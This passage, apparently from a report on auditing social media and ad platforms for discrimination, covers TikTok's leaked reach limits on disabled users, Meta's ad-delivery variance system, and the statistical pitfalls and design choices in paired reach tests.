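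The researchers then advertised 11 real types of job, but used only adult faces and varied only race and gender. Showing a Black face raised the share of viewers who were Black by about 10 percentage points, while the face's gender had no clear effect. An employer who illustrates a vacancy with young faces may therefore reach fewer older people, but this experiment did not test that.

The wording effect that Burn and colleagues measured is separate, because it works on people who have already seen the advertisement.

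Researchers can use artificial accounts to test what a system shows its users. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) cites an audit in which TikTok showed more similar advertisements to two accounts posing as 18-year-olds than to accounts posing as 13-year-olds. A test of job advertisements could count the vacancies shown to accounts posing as 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds.

After a 2022 settlement with the US government about housing advertisements, Meta, which owns Facebook, built a system to reduce some disparities in who sees them. The system changes bids when the audience that sees an advertisement differs too much from the audience eligible to see it. Meta also applies the system to job advertisements, but it covers only gender and estimated race, not age or disability. Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department.

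*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this system by running the same advertisements with and without it. The system reduced the disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person. The settlement also counts views instead of people, so a platform could meet its target by showing a vacancy repeatedly to the same few women.

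### TikTok's limits on disabled users

The clearest evidence on how disability affects a post's reach comes from leaked moderation rules, which the German news site netzpolitik.org described in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*. TikTok told its moderators to mark videos of disabled people as "Risk 4", which limited the videos to viewers in the country of upload. A video from Germany could reach at most 5.5 million users instead of about a billion.

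TikTok applied a stricter limit, "Auto R", to users it considered especially vulnerable to bullying. Once one of their videos passed a certain number of views, it no longer appeared in the For You feed, the recommended videos shown when the app opens. The rules listed facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. Moderators had about half a minute on average to judge whether someone had such a condition. TikTok also kept a list of 24 accounts to limit, including some of people who were simply fat or had a rainbow flag in their profile.

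The rules applied until at least September 2019. TikTok said it had introduced them to prevent bullying, had never meant them as a long-term solution and had since replaced them.

A paired test could easily have missed the stricter limit, which took effect only after a video came up for review, at 6,000 to 10,000 views. If a tester had posted matched videos from two new accounts, with only one video mentioning autism, and each had received 500 views, the limit would have affected neither. The country restriction would have been easier to find once a moderator had applied it, because a tester could have used an account abroad to check whether each video was available.

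No one seems to have published a paired test of how a creator's age or disability affects the reach of their posts. Many users suspect platforms of shadowbanning, or secretly limiting the reach of certain people or topics. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes how marginalised users test each other's suspicions and share the results. These users' reports can suggest what to test, but a fall in views can have many causes.

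Evidence on disability is just as limited for job recommendations and advertisements. The experiments described here varied gender, race or apparent age, but not disability.

### How three clicks become 1,860 views

Even with a perfectly matched pair, a difference in reach is harder to interpret than a difference in callbacks. Suppose a tester publishes two equally appealing posts, one by a 30-year-old and one by a 60-year-old. The platform shows each to 100 people in the first hour. By chance, the younger person's post gets 12 clicks and the older person's gets 9. For every click, the platform shows the post to 20 more people in the next hour. After the first hour, exactly 10% of each post's viewers click on it.

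| Hour | Views, younger person's post | Views, older person's post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 240 | 180 |
| 3 | 480 | 360 |
| 4 | 960 | 720 |
| 5 | 1,920 | 1,440 |
| 6 | 3,840 | 2,880 |
| Total | 7,540 | 5,680 |

The older person's post ends up with 1,860 fewer views, a gap of 25%, although age affected neither the platform's ranking nor the viewers' clicks. If both posts have a true click rate of 10%, their click counts will differ by at least three in the first hour more than half the time. A platform that promoted only posts with at least ten early clicks would produce a much larger gap, because the older person's post would stop at 100 views.

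A standard significance test can make this chance difference look like overwhelming evidence. If the tester treats each view as an independent coin toss, the split of 7,540 to 5,680 gives a McNemar-type statistic of 262, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. The 21 clicks that caused the split give a statistic of 0.43, which is well below that threshold.

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show the problem with real data. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour and compared opposing political sides. The gap on Israel and Palestine had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶ when they treated the hourly readings as independent, but 0.81 when they used one value per account. When they assigned the political labels at random, the hourly analysis still produced a significant gap 95% of the time. Despite the enormous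 number of views, the study had too few accounts to rule out a moderate gap.

Feedback can also magnify a real preference among viewers. Suppose 10% of viewers click on the younger person's post and 9.5% on the older person's, with the same platform rule and no random variation. By the sixth hour, the older person's post gets 23% fewer views. Age caused that gap, but through the viewers' preference. A tester cannot tell from reach figures alone whether such a gap came from viewers or from a rule like TikTok's.

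The two posts may also compete for the same places in the feed. If 100 people see the younger person's post instead of the older person's, the gap in views grows by 200, because the first post gains 100 views and the second loses 100. Two job applications can compete for an interview too, but an employer can usually invite both applicants.

Finally, the two posts may reach different kinds of people. In *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), 34,419 Instagram users saw 24 advertisements whose pictures varied in skin tone and cropping. Women made up between 39% and 84% of the viewers, depending on the type of picture. A difference in "likes" could therefore come from Meta's choice of audience, the viewers' preferences or both.

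### Designs that limit these problems

Zhang and Kuhn recorded the first recommendations to avoid feedback from the test profiles' own behaviour. For advertisements, researchers can test whether software responds to a picture by making it too faint for users to see. Neither method measures the total effect on reach, which includes what happens after people start clicking.

To measure that total, a tester needs many independent pairs and should analyse one gap per pair. Chance will give the younger person's post the early lead in some pairs and the older person's in others. Some pairs should be identical, including in age, to show how much the results for two posts differ by chance. Posting the same material from different accounts may look suspicious to the platform, so the tester should use different videos of similar quality and swap the ages between them.

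Competition is easier to prevent with advertisements. The tester can randomly split a list of people in half and target one advertisement at each half at the same time, so that the two advertisements don't compete for the same people. The platform still chooses whom to reach within each half, so the final audiences may differ.

The strongest design is an experiment inside the platform. Ibrahim and Girmay describe studies during the 2020 US election in which researchers randomly changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Researchers could similarly switch off one input to the ranking system at random, such as a creator's estimated age, and measure how reach changes. Outsiders cannot do this without the platform's cooperation.

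### Data from inside the platform

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers studying systemic risks such as discrimination can also request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This covers TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, but most job boards are too small.

Internal records could show who was offered each post, how the system scored it and whether a moderator had limited it. In the example with three clicks, they would show that both posts started with the same score and diverged only after the first hour. Under TikTok's old rules, they would have shown the "Auto R" label. But a right to request data does not allow researchers to run an experiment, and if they rely on records of ordinary use, they would still be comparing creators who differ in more than age or disability.

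Artificial accounts remain useful for checking what a platform reports. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) proposes comparing accounts aged 14 to 17 with accounts aged 18 to 25 to test whether a platform obeys the Act's restrictions on profiling minors for advertising. Under its rule, testers conclude that profiling occurs if the younger accounts do not get significantly fewer personalised advertisements. That rule needs changing, because a test with too few accounts would find no significant difference, and testers would wrongly conclude that a law-abiding platform was profiling minors.

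Disability poses a further difficulty because platforms rarely have reliable records of who is disabled, so researchers may have to infer it. Imana and Korolova (2024) found that errors in such inferences can make an audit miss a real disparity (*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*). Suppose disabled people make up 30% of one advertisement's audience and 10% of another's. If the inference identifies 60% of disabled people and wrongly labels 10% of everyone else as disabled, the audiences appear to be 25% and 15% disabled, and the measured gap is 10 points instead of 20.

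A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them. In this example, the measured gap is half the true gap, because 60% minus 10% is 50%. Estimating the error rates requires a group of people who have said whether they are disabled. If enough of them agree to share what their feeds show, researchers can directly compare the vacancies they see, without guessing who is disabled.
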